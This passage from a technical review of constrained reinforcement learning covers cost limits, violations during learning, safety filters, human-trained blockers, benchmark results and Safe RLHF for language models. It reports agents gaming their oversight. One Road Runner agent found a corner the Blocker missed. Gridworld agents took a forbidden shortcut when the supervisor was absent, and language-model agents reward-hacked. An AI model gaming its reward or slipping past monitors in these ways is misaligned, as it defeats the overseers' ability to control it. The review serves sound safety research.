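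A limit of 0 also leaves no room for a safety margin. No policy can have a cost below 0, so the Slater constant is 0. The formula for the number of episodes that strict compliance requires divides by the square of that constant, so it no longer gives a finite answer. Testing can't confirm compliance either. After 300 episodes without a crossing, the designer can be only about 95% confident that the robot crosses in fewer than 1% of episodes.

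Limits on expected values are easier to work with than limits that must hold with certainty, and they cover more than safety. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) lets the designer define several measurements of behaviour and require their expected values to lie in any chosen convex set, meaning a set that contains every average of its members. In the paper's grid-world example, the agent has to keep its route short, rarely hit a rock and visit the squares almost equally often. The algorithm runs a standard reinforcement learning method repeatedly, each time using a different weighting of the measurements as the reward, then mixes the resulting policies. This works because the expected measurements of a mixture are the average of those of its policies, a property that limits requiring certainty lack.

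An algorithm can sometimes guarantee that it will satisfy a limit on an expected value even while it is learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs satisfies such a limit.

Wagner and colleagues accept expected limits for quantities such as wear or resource use, and give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. An expected limit suits wear, which builds up over many episodes, because the average determines how often parts need replacing. It is less suitable for the battery, because a robot that uses 80% of its charge on average may still run out in some episodes. The robot's designer probably wants a positive limit that holds with certainty, as in the two-delivery task.

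One robot may need to avoid all collisions, keep battery use within a limit on every trip, and keep expected wear within another limit. Liu and colleagues report a similar mixture in their work on dividing a communications network among users, which combined cumulative constraints with explicit and implicit instantaneous ones. They consider methods for such mixtures an open problem.

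## Why limits are broken during learning

The third difficulty Liu and colleagues name is that a model-free agent, which starts with no knowledge of its environment, "will inevitably violate the constraints" as it learns. Whether violations are inevitable depends mostly on what the agent or a supervisor knows beforehand.

### Two environments that look the same

Suppose the two-route robot has a cost limit of 0 and has only ever taken the long route. The short route has a cost of 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. The robot's experience so far would be the same in both environments, so it must behave the same in both. If it tries the short route, it breaks the limit in B. If it never does, it misses out on 4 reward per episode in A, or 4,000 over 1,000 episodes. No algorithm can avoid this choice, because the robot can only find out which environment it is in by taking the short route.

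Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the same argument in *Trial without Error* about catastrophic actions, those a human overseer would not accept even once. They write that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will not avoid such an action until it has tried it or a similar one. In a post about the paper, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that agents "first need to cause a catastrophe" to learn to avoid one.

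An agent that doesn't know of any safe action may be unable to guarantee that it stays within the limit. Suppose one of the robot's two routes crosses the restricted area, but the robot doesn't know which, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. If it goes left with probability p, its expected cost is p if the left route is the restricted one and 1 − p if the right route is. These add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.2 or less, and any starting policy breaks the limit in at least one of the two environments. Choosing by coin toss breaks it by 0.3 in both. After one episode the robot knows which route is restricted, so it can avoid further violations.

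However, a positive limit can leave room for a safe test. Suppose the robot knows that the long route has zero cost and the short route has a cost of at most 1. If it takes the short route with probability 0.2, its expected cost is at most 0.2 in either environment, and it needs five episodes on average to learn which environment it is in. The robot may enter the restricted area during the test, but the limit allows that.

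By this argument, an agent without prior knowledge can't guarantee compliance, but it can still comply by luck. For example, a robot that starts on the long route in environment B and never tries the other one commits no violations.

### Exploration and forgetting

An agent may still take an action after learning that it has a cost. If the robot has a limit of 0 and has learned the costs of both routes correctly, but still chooses at random with probability ε = 0.1, as DQN does, it takes the short route in half of those random choices. It therefore crosses in 5% of episodes, or about 50 times in 1,000.

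Longer episodes make this worse. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps per episode, and at each step one of its four actions has a cost of 1. With ε = 0.1, the agent randomly picks the costly action on 2.5% of steps, and 92% of episodes contain at least one violation. Reducing ε to 0.01, the final value that Saunders and colleagues used for their DQN agent, lowers that to 22%. The expected cost per episode is then 0.25, which still exceeds a limit of 0.2.

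Policy-gradient methods explore by drawing actions from the policy itself. If a vehicle aims to drive 20 cm from an edge and its position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 cm, it goes over the edge on about 2.3% of steps. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of going over at least once is 90%.

A designer can switch off the randomness once training is over, or restrict random choices to actions already known to be safe. But Saunders and colleagues found that randomness wasn't the main cause of repeated violations in their version of the video game Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. A separate program blocked these moves, and they counted how often the agent attempted one:

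| Catastrophes attempted per episode | Learning switched on | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always chosen | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's actions eliminated its last few attempts at catastrophic actions when learning was switched off, but while the agent was still learning, it kept making attempts with or without the randomness. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

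Another agent could make the forbidden moves but received a penalty larger than the most it could earn in an episode. Its rate of catastrophes fell but didn't appear to reach 0. As the agent got better at avoiding the bottom of the screen, it had fewer penalties to learn from.

### Accidents that rarely happen

So far one trial has been enough to reveal a cost. If the short route instead causes an accident on one trip in 1,000, a robot that takes it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of having no accident. It would then estimate the cost as 0.

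To rule out an accident rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the robot needs enough accident-free trips, n, that a route with that rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≈ 3,000 trips. If the true accident rate is 0.1%, those trips will cause three accidents on average, with a 95% chance of at least one, so the test is harmless only if the route was already safe.

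Comparing two risky routes takes even more trials. Suppose one has an accident rate of 0.1% per trip and the other 0.2%. A conventional statistical test, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about 23,500 trips on each route. There would be about 70 accidents across the two routes.

A simulator could provide the trials without the harm if it reproduced the rare event accurately. Saunders and colleagues doubt that this is possible for many tasks involving people, where safety matters most, because people may change their behaviour in response to the machine.

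### How to count violations

Researchers who study violations during training usually add them up over episodes. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be the policies the agent uses in successive episodes. The more lenient total, called weak violation, is

max(0, Σ (J_C(πₜ) − d))

Episodes below the limit count as negative here, so they can offset episodes above it. Strong violation adds up only the excesses:

Σ max(0, J_C(πₜ) − d)

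For the two-route robot, with its limit of 0.2, the two measures can give very different results:

| Expected cost in five successive episodes | Weak violation | Strong violation | Is the last policy feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | No |

The second row has the same costs as the cycle that an oscillating multiplier can produce. Over 1,000 such episodes, the weak violation is still 0, while the strong violation is 160.

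In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) argue for the strong measure in applications where later caution can't undo earlier harm. They give the example of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. The choice of measure matters less if every unit of cost does the same damage. The expected number of crossings over the five episodes is one in the first, second and last rows, so a designer who cares only about the number of crossings has no reason to prefer any of them.

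Neither measure counts individual crossings, so a crossing under a feasible policy adds nothing to either total.

### What "zero violation" can mean

Some algorithms come with a proof of zero constraint violation, but the proof may still allow violations early in training, as *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) notes in a footnote. The guarantee should be read as a bound on the total violation, so the average shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of training. If the robot's total excess came to 40 crossings, its average excess would be 0.04 per episode after 1,000 episodes and 0.00004 after a million, even though all 40 extra crossings had happened.

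Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm plans with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as the agent learns more. The agent knows the cost of every action from the start and has to learn only the transition probabilities. Even so, the researchers expect early violations, because an agent that doesn't know where its actions lead can't calculate its expected cost.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) also tightens the limit, but for a policy-gradient method. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0, so the first policy update follows reward alone and can exceed the limit. The paper's guarantee gives the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach zero violation, but doesn't cover the policies used before then.

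### Safety margins that shrink

Zuo and colleagues wanted to control strong violation during training without giving the agent a known safe policy. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and adds two features:

- A safety margin below the limit is wide at first, when the agent's estimates are poor, and shrinks over time.
- Extra terms reward randomness in the policy and discourage a large multiplier. These terms damp the usual oscillations, and their weight also shrinks over time.

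The proof compares the margin with the possible error in each episode separately. In simplified form, the excess cost in episode t is at most

max(0, learning errorₜ + bias from the extra termsₜ − marginₜ)

Earlier proofs needed only the sum of the margins to cover the sum of the errors, which is enough for weak violation. For strong violation, a large margin in one episode can't make up for a small one in another. Zuo and colleagues therefore make the margin shrink no faster than the errors, in proportion to t^(−1/6) apart from a logarithmic factor. From some point on, the margin covers the error in every episode, so the excess is 0.

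The total strong violation is then "near-constant", meaning it grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes. For the earlier algorithms in the comparison, the guaranteed upper bounds on this violation grow at least as fast as √T.

The drawback is that reward improves more slowly. Over T episodes, the agent's total shortfall, counting only episodes in which it does worse than the best feasible policy, can grow as fast as T^(5/6). In that case, the average shortfall per episode shrinks as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. If the total shortfall grew as √T, halving the average would take only four times as many.

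The constant can also be very large. The proof covers episodes only once the margin has fallen to half the Slater constant, because a wider margin might leave no feasible policy. Before that, it allows for the largest possible violation in every episode. The robot's Slater constant is 0.2, so its margin must fall to 0.1. Even if the margin were exactly t^(−1/6), this would take a million episodes, and the theorem's formula has additional factors that would probably increase that number.

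Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small, randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Its violation stayed close to 0, while two other algorithms oscillated and kept accumulating strong violation. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the better of the two. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution, so the tests show that the design can work but don't cover the settings for which the theorem holds.

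### When costs change gradually

The argument from two environments fails if the agent has a reason to rule out the harmful environment, such as an assumption that similar actions have similar costs.

Suppose a robot can choose how far away to pass a group of people. At 5 metres its expected cost is 0.05, the limit is 0.2, and the designer knows that the cost can't rise by more than 0.1 per metre. The robot can therefore safely move 1.5 metres closer. If it then measures a cost of 0.08 at 3.5 metres, it can move another 1.2 metres closer. It gradually approaches the limit without exceeding it, although it had never tried any of these distances.

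Gaussian-process methods apply this reasoning statistically. For each untested action, a Gaussian process estimates the constrained quantity and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty grows as the action becomes less similar to those already tested. The agent tries an action only if the upper end of the likely range is within the limit.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) describes safe Bayesian optimisation as a standard method for learning safely. It has worked on real systems, but it usually handles only a few adjustable parameters and ignores how one decision affects the next. Other methods handle sequences of decisions and guarantee safety throughout learning, but they require too much computation for large problems.

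The assumption that cost changes gradually between nearby positions is false for a restricted area with a sharp boundary. The cost is 0 one step outside the boundary and 1 one step inside, so a safe measurement at one position is little evidence that the next is safe. A guarantee based on this assumption would not apply there.

### Starting from a safe policy

SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues introduce, starts with a cautious policy that already satisfies the constraint. This policy might come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent also learns a model of how the environment responds, including how uncertain each prediction is. Before each action, it does the following:

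1. It adds up the cost of the episode so far.
2. It estimates the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. It increases this estimate where the model is uncertain.
3. If the total is below the limit, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy.

Suppose the cost limit is 1, the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.3, and the estimated future cost is 0.4. If uncertainty adds 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the agent goes ahead. If uncertainty adds 0.4, the total is 1.1 and the cautious policy takes over. As the agent collects data, the uncertainty shrinks, so it can try actions it would have rejected earlier.

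The agent does its riskier experiments inside the model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that earns more than the cautious policy. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, which helps it discover more safe policies.

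Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent satisfies the constraint in every training episode. Its average reward also approaches that of the best feasible policy, so it doesn't have to be overcautious forever. The proof has several assumptions:

- The cautious policy satisfies the constraint under every model that is plausible at the start.
- The environment's response to actions is smooth, as are the rewards and costs, and the designer knows how quickly each can change.
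- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The true environment stays within the model's stated range of uncertainty.

The constraint is still a limit on expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states to future work.

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues used a group of neural networks as the model and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The theorem guarantees safety only if that disagreement reflects the real error. They trained cautious policies in environments that responded slightly differently from the real task, then continued training on the real task. In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout learning, and none of the other methods that stayed within the limit clearly outperformed it.

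They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In five training runs with different random seeds, the car satisfied the constraint throughout and ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is better evidence than a simulation because the car had to cope with real delays and disturbances. However, the task was short and used a fixed set of obstacles, and they already had a safe policy from a simulator.

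### Learning a safety filter

A designer may have no cautious policy to start from. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) replaces such a policy with a filter that the agent learns. The method, Dyna-SAuR, needs some initial data and a definition of failure, such as a robot falling over.

The agent first trains a model on the data. It then trains the filter entirely within the model, rewarding it for avoiding failures and situations where the model is unreliable. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each successful step and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for leaving the reliable, safe region, which is 100 if γ = 0.99. Like a safety layer, the filter replaces each disallowed action with the nearest allowed one.

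With the filter in place, the agent acts in the real environment and collects more data. The new data make the model reliable in more situations, and the agent trains a less restrictive filter for the next round.

Avoiding uncertain regions addresses the argument from two environments. If the model's prediction of whether an action is harmful is too uncertain, the agent avoids the action until nearby experience has made the prediction more reliable. But this can fail if the model is confident and mistaken. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region treated as reliable.

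Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each. In the CartPole task, the agent had to move a cart to a goal while balancing a pole, and it failed at most once per run. In the harder Walker task, it controlled a two-legged robot. In both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, which included a Lagrangian version of PPO. A related method with no safety mechanism earned more reward.

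These counts start after the initial data collection. To keep the comparison equal, Eisele and colleagues let the methods that couldn't use recorded data interact with the environment for the same number of steps before counting began. However, a designer without data has to collect some first, and the filter can't prevent failures during that period. Even one failure in a CartPole run is a violation, so the experiment doesn't contradict the claim that an agent without a guarantee may violate its constraints.

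### A human who blocks actions

A human overseer can also supply the missing knowledge. Saunders and colleagues tested this in three Atari games: Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. They counted it as a catastrophe if the agent shot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders or lost a life on the first level of Road Runner.

For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

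| Game | Result with blocking |
|---|---|
| Pong | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. These agents were model-free, so a model-free agent can learn without causing a single catastrophe if someone else knows what to block. In Pong, the same Blocker worked for agents it hadn't been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

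Road Runner was harder because the agent could increase its score by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat the first level and earn more points than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to 0. An agent that maximises reward can find the gaps in a filter if exploiting them increases its reward.

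The human also needs enough time to react and must be able to prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. All three games allowed last-moment prevention by design. In many real tasks, the decisive mistake happens long before the catastrophe, so the human would have to understand the task well enough to recognise that mistake.

Labour is a further obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time required as

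time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker

For Pong, the human has to watch for 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The agent was untrained at first and attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, they occurred only about once in 100,000 observations. If catastrophes had been this rare from the start, the human would have had to watch for about 110 days.

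The safer the agent is, the longer it takes to collect enough examples of danger, because accidents are rarer. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to watch the agent play Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, for at least a year.

Later work tries to reduce this burden. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind generally relied on a human operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. It gives those decisions to a second agent, which learns alongside the first, and keeps human takeover as a backup. But the second agent also has to learn what is dangerous, so the system still depends on the human for dangers that neither agent has encountered.

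### Which violations are inevitable

Agents break constraints during learning more because they lack prior knowledge than because they lack a model, though Liu and colleagues connect the problem with model-free learning. Agarwal and colleagues' agent builds a model but can still violate its constraints early on, because it starts without data. Saunders and colleagues' agents had no model, but they caused no catastrophes in two games because a human had shown the Blocker what to prevent.

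Violations during learning are inevitable only in the sense that, without information about which policies are feasible, no algorithm can guarantee that its first policy will satisfy the limit in every possible environment. An agent that knows one feasible policy can always comply by repeating it, but it may have to give up reward unless it also has some basis for judging untried actions.

Trial and error doesn't always make violations inevitable. SOOPER's guarantee covers every training episode if its assumptions hold, and the race car shows that the method can work on a physical system. Early violations also don't have to continue throughout training, since FlexDOME keeps their total nearly constant without starting from a safe policy. But if a robot must never hit anyone, even a few violations are too many, so its designer has to supply the knowledge it needs to avoid them before it starts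 to learn.

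## Measured violations in benchmarks and language models

Testing whether unconstrained methods break limits requires a task with a measured cost and an agent that learns from reward alone. Many published comparisons lack such an agent because they compare only constrained algorithms. Studies that include one generally find that it breaks the limit, although benchmark designers tend to choose tasks in which reward and cost conflict.

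### Hidden and visible constraints in gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two agents on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agents were Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns value estimates. The agent moves one square at a time and loses 1 point per step, and in several tasks it gains 50 points for reaching a goal. Each task also has a second score that measures what the designers want. In some tasks, this score differs from the reward and is hidden from the agent.

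In one task, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so that the agent could still put it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for both routes:

| Route | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
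| Push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

Rainbow and A2C both learned to earn high rewards without regard to where the box ended up. A penalty of more than 2 for cornering the box would have made the longer route earn more reward.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can seem unfair, since the agent can't see the score the researchers use to judge it. Another of their tasks avoids this objection. A robot has to cross an island without touching the water, and at every step it observes its distance from the nearest water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. According to the paper, neither algorithm could handle the side constraint, so "it just gets ignored".

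The island task is evidence about violations during learning, not about the trained policy. Entering the water ends the episode, so a robot that does so forfeits the 50 points for reaching the goal. The reward alone therefore gave the agents a reason to learn to avoid the water, and the constraint didn't bind.

A third task comes close to a controlled experiment. A supervisor is present at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses points for crossing a certain square only if the supervisor is present. Both agents learned to take the short path across that square when the supervisor was absent. The square and the algorithms were the same in both cases, but the reward included a penalty in only one.

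Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds. They discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable, so the reported averages are a poor guide to how reliably these agents learn. Discarding these runs matters less for the claim about constraints, which concerns agents that succeed in maximising reward.

Language models can fail the same tests. In the box task, the agents in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) had an average visible reward of 32.3 and an average hidden score of 22.8. If the penalties were those of the original task (10 for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall), the gap of 9.5 means that the box ended up in a corner in at least 90% of episodes. But the agents' average visible reward was also well below the 43 points for the safe route, so reward maximisation can't fully explain their failures.

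### Robots that ignore their constraints

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured constraint violations in four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They trained two strong algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five seeds each. Both algorithms learn value estimates, but D4PG uses a deterministic policy and DMPO uses a stochastic one.

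Each constraint was either satisfied or broken at every step. The cart, for example, had to stay within part of its track and below a maximum acceleration, and the pole had to move slowly when it was nearly upright. The learner ignored these constraints, and the researchers counted how often it broke them.

A setting between 0 and 1 made the constraints stricter or looser. Since the agent didn't use the constraints, this setting could only change how much of its behaviour counted as a violation. Within an episode, violations were more frequent while the cart swung back and forth to raise the pole, so a low average over the episode can hide a short period in which the agent breaks several constraints.

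Engineers often put a separate safety controller around a learned one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that the learned controller still needs information about the constraints, because otherwise it may rely on the safety controller to intervene.

In 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* introduced harder tasks in which simulated robots move through cluttered spaces to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. The environment reports a cost when a robot enters a hazardous area or touches something it shouldn't. The layout changes at random between episodes, so the robot can't memorise a safe path.

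OpenAI compared ordinary PPO and TRPO with versions that add a Lagrange multiplier, and with CPO. The versions with a multiplier did better than CPO, reversing an earlier result. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but the reversal shows how much the ranking of constrained algorithms can depend on the test. For this reason, *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark based partly on Safety Gym, calls for a single platform with controlled environments.

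### What PPO and TRPO score when cost is measured

*Safety-Gymnasium* succeeds Safety Gym, with more robots and tasks. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, reports results for unconstrained methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its learning curves cover 10 million steps and mark an episode cost limit of 25.

| Robot and task | TRPO return | TRPO cost | PPO return | PPO cost |
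|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal 1 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 33.4 | 58.1 |
| Point, Goal 1 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 25.4 | 55.7 |
| Point, Goal 2 | 25.6 | 202.3 | 25.5 | 159.3 |
| Point, Button 2 | 28.8 | 170.3 | 25.9 | 166.6 |

Every average cost was about two to eight times the limit. A basic policy-gradient method and the natural policy gradient, from which TRPO developed, also exceeded the limit on all four tasks.

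The most informative comparison is between the two Goal tasks for the Point robot. Goal 2 has more hazards than Goal 1, so avoiding them would require more detours, which would probably lower the robot's return. PPO's return was almost the same in both tasks, but its cost was nearly three times as high in Goal 2, as one would expect if the agent heads for its goals and drives through any hazards on the way.

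Some training runs may have stayed within the limit. PPO's cost on Goal 1 with the Point robot averages 55.7 with a reported spread of 35.6, a range that includes the limit. TRPO's spread is only 11.3, so its violation is clearer. On Goal 2 and Button 2, the limit lies outside the spread for every unconstrained method.

*OmniSafe* also describes algorithms that stop an episode once its cost exceeds the allowed range, which is why some of them record a cost of exactly 25. That score shows only where the episode stopped, though it looks like perfect compliance with the limit. Until then, the agent could have been entering hazards at the same rate as a PPO agent.

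Designers build conflicts between reward and constraint into the benchmark tasks, because a task without one would not distinguish a constrained algorithm from PPO. In Safety-Gymnasium's Velocity tasks, the robot earns more reward by moving faster, but the constraint limits its speed. In the Circle tasks, the most rewarding path would follow a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The results support the claim that unconstrained methods break constraints that bind, but they don't show how often constraints bind outside benchmarks.

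### Constrained agents with a limit of zero

More recently, Wagner and colleagues tested how well constrained algorithms work when no cost is acceptable. They compared SB-TRPO with ten other constrained algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the cost limit set to 0. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps with five seeds and measured the average cost and the share of episodes without any cost.

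These are some of the results for the Point robot on Goal 2. CUP projects each update towards policies it estimates to be feasible, while C-TRPO reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies.

| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
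| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

None of the methods kept the cost at 0. CPO and C-TRPO came closest, but their returns were negative, so they had hardly learned the task. On an easier task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward below a speed limit, SB-TRPO and CPO avoided violations in almost every episode and had returns of 860 and 880 respectively.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that the remaining violations on the harder tasks have causes common to many methods, particularly rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates from limited samples. This would help explain why such different algorithms all still violate the constraints.

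The share of episodes without a cost shows how often violations occur, which an average cost can't show. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would satisfy the usual limit of 25, but 32% of its episodes included a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. TRPO with a multiplier had a similar average cost overall but fewer unsafe episodes, so the average cost of its unsafe episodes must have been higher, at about 81.

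Wagner and colleagues didn't include ordinary PPO or TRPO, so their comparison can't show how much each method lowered the cost. OmniSafe reports a return of 25.5 and a cost of 159 for PPO on the same task. Compared with this table, those figures suggest that the constrained methods lowered the cost but lost most of the available reward. Some of the difference may instead come from the studies' different software and training lengths, and perhaps different versions of the task.

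The limit also affects which algorithm looks best. Most of the older algorithms were designed for a positive limit. Wagner and colleagues took these algorithms from SafePO, the library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium, and kept its default settings. Some of the algorithms might have done better with settings chosen for a limit of 0.

On the hopping task, PPO with a multiplier completed an average of 58% of episodes without a cost, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across five seeds. Because the share must lie between 0% and 100%, a spread this large means that some runs were almost always safe and others almost never. Five seeds are not many when runs differ this much, and a designer who trained one such robot could get either result.

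### Infeasible actions before correction

With an explicit constraint on each action, a safety layer can reduce violations in the environment to 0, however bad the policy's own choices are. To find out what the policy has learned, researchers have to look at its actions before the safety layer corrects them.

Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints of this kind. One of their examples is

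|s₁a₁| + |s₂a₂| ≤ 1

where s₁ and s₂ describe the state and a₁ and a₂ are the two parts of the action. If the state gives the speeds of two joints and the action sets their torques, this formula limits the robot's total power. The simulator accepts only feasible actions and stops if it receives any other.

According to Brahmanage and colleagues, the policy network usually proposes infeasible actions at the start of training, so the safety layer must correct it often. These corrections can hide the network's mistakes from the learning algorithm. Suppose an action may not exceed 1. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 both become 1 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate that 1.5 was closer to the limit.

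Their alternative is a normalising flow, a neural network that converts simple random numbers into actions and can also do the reverse. During training, the target weight for each action is

weight = e^(−1000V)

where V measures how far the action violates the constraints. A feasible action has a weight of 1. If V is only 0.01, the weight is already down to about 0.00005. The flow therefore learns to spread its output over the feasible actions and avoid the rest. The agent then learns, using SAC, which inputs to give the flow.

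The flow can still make mistakes, so the method keeps a safety layer as a backup. On several benchmarks, Brahmanage and colleagues report less than a tenth as many violations as the best earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Because all of these methods use the constraint in some way, the comparison measures how much they depend on correction and can't show how often an ordinary policy would choose a forbidden action.

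The same approach can handle implicit constraints on the next state by using a formula learned from the experience of an agent that acts at random. The share of "feasible" actions then depends on how accurate the formula is.

### Language models and the reward for helpfulness

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the user's request and the text it has written so far, and its action is the next word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model on this objective:

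maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the request, y is the response, and R is the reward model's score. The last term, weighted by β, penalises divergence from a reference policy, which is normally the language model before this stage of training.

If R measures only helpfulness, the objective contains no limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and training on helpfulness alone would make it more likely.

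The reference model may itself be unsafe. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a language model that gave harmful responses to 53% of the requests in their evaluation. Keeping the trained model close to Alpaca-7B would not have made harmful responses rare.

Developers usually take some account of harm. They can ask people for a single overall preference that covers both helpfulness and harm, or include requests designed to provoke harmful answers. This puts harm into the reward, much like a penalty, but nobody states the limit or the penalty weight, and the trade-off depends on how the people comparing the responses judge them.

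### Separate models for reward and cost

Dai and colleagues treated the problem as constrained optimisation. They asked people to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe according to 14 categories of harm. They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

For a pair of responses in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model minimises

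−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where C is the predicted cost, σ is the sigmoid function, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. It depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The other two terms push harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below 0.

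This gives the costs a fixed zero point, which is necessary for setting a limit but not for a reward model. The cost models from the three rounds of training put between 85% and 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero. The remaining errors matter because training can enforce a limit only on the predicted cost.

Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. They considered this difficult to achieve with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

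E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The average cost must be no higher than −d, where d is a number the designer chooses. PPO trains the language model on reward minus λ times cost, and λ changes in response to the measured average cost.

The researchers ran the whole process three times, each time with new responses, new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round, they also looked for requests that made the current model produce harmful responses, and added these to the data. On the evaluation set, human judges labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the model's responses after the third round.

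The model also became more helpful. In human comparisons, its Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer it to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

Much of the fall from 53% to 2.45% may be due to the new data and the deliberate search for weaknesses rather than to the constraint. Two further experiments come closer to isolating the constraint's effect.

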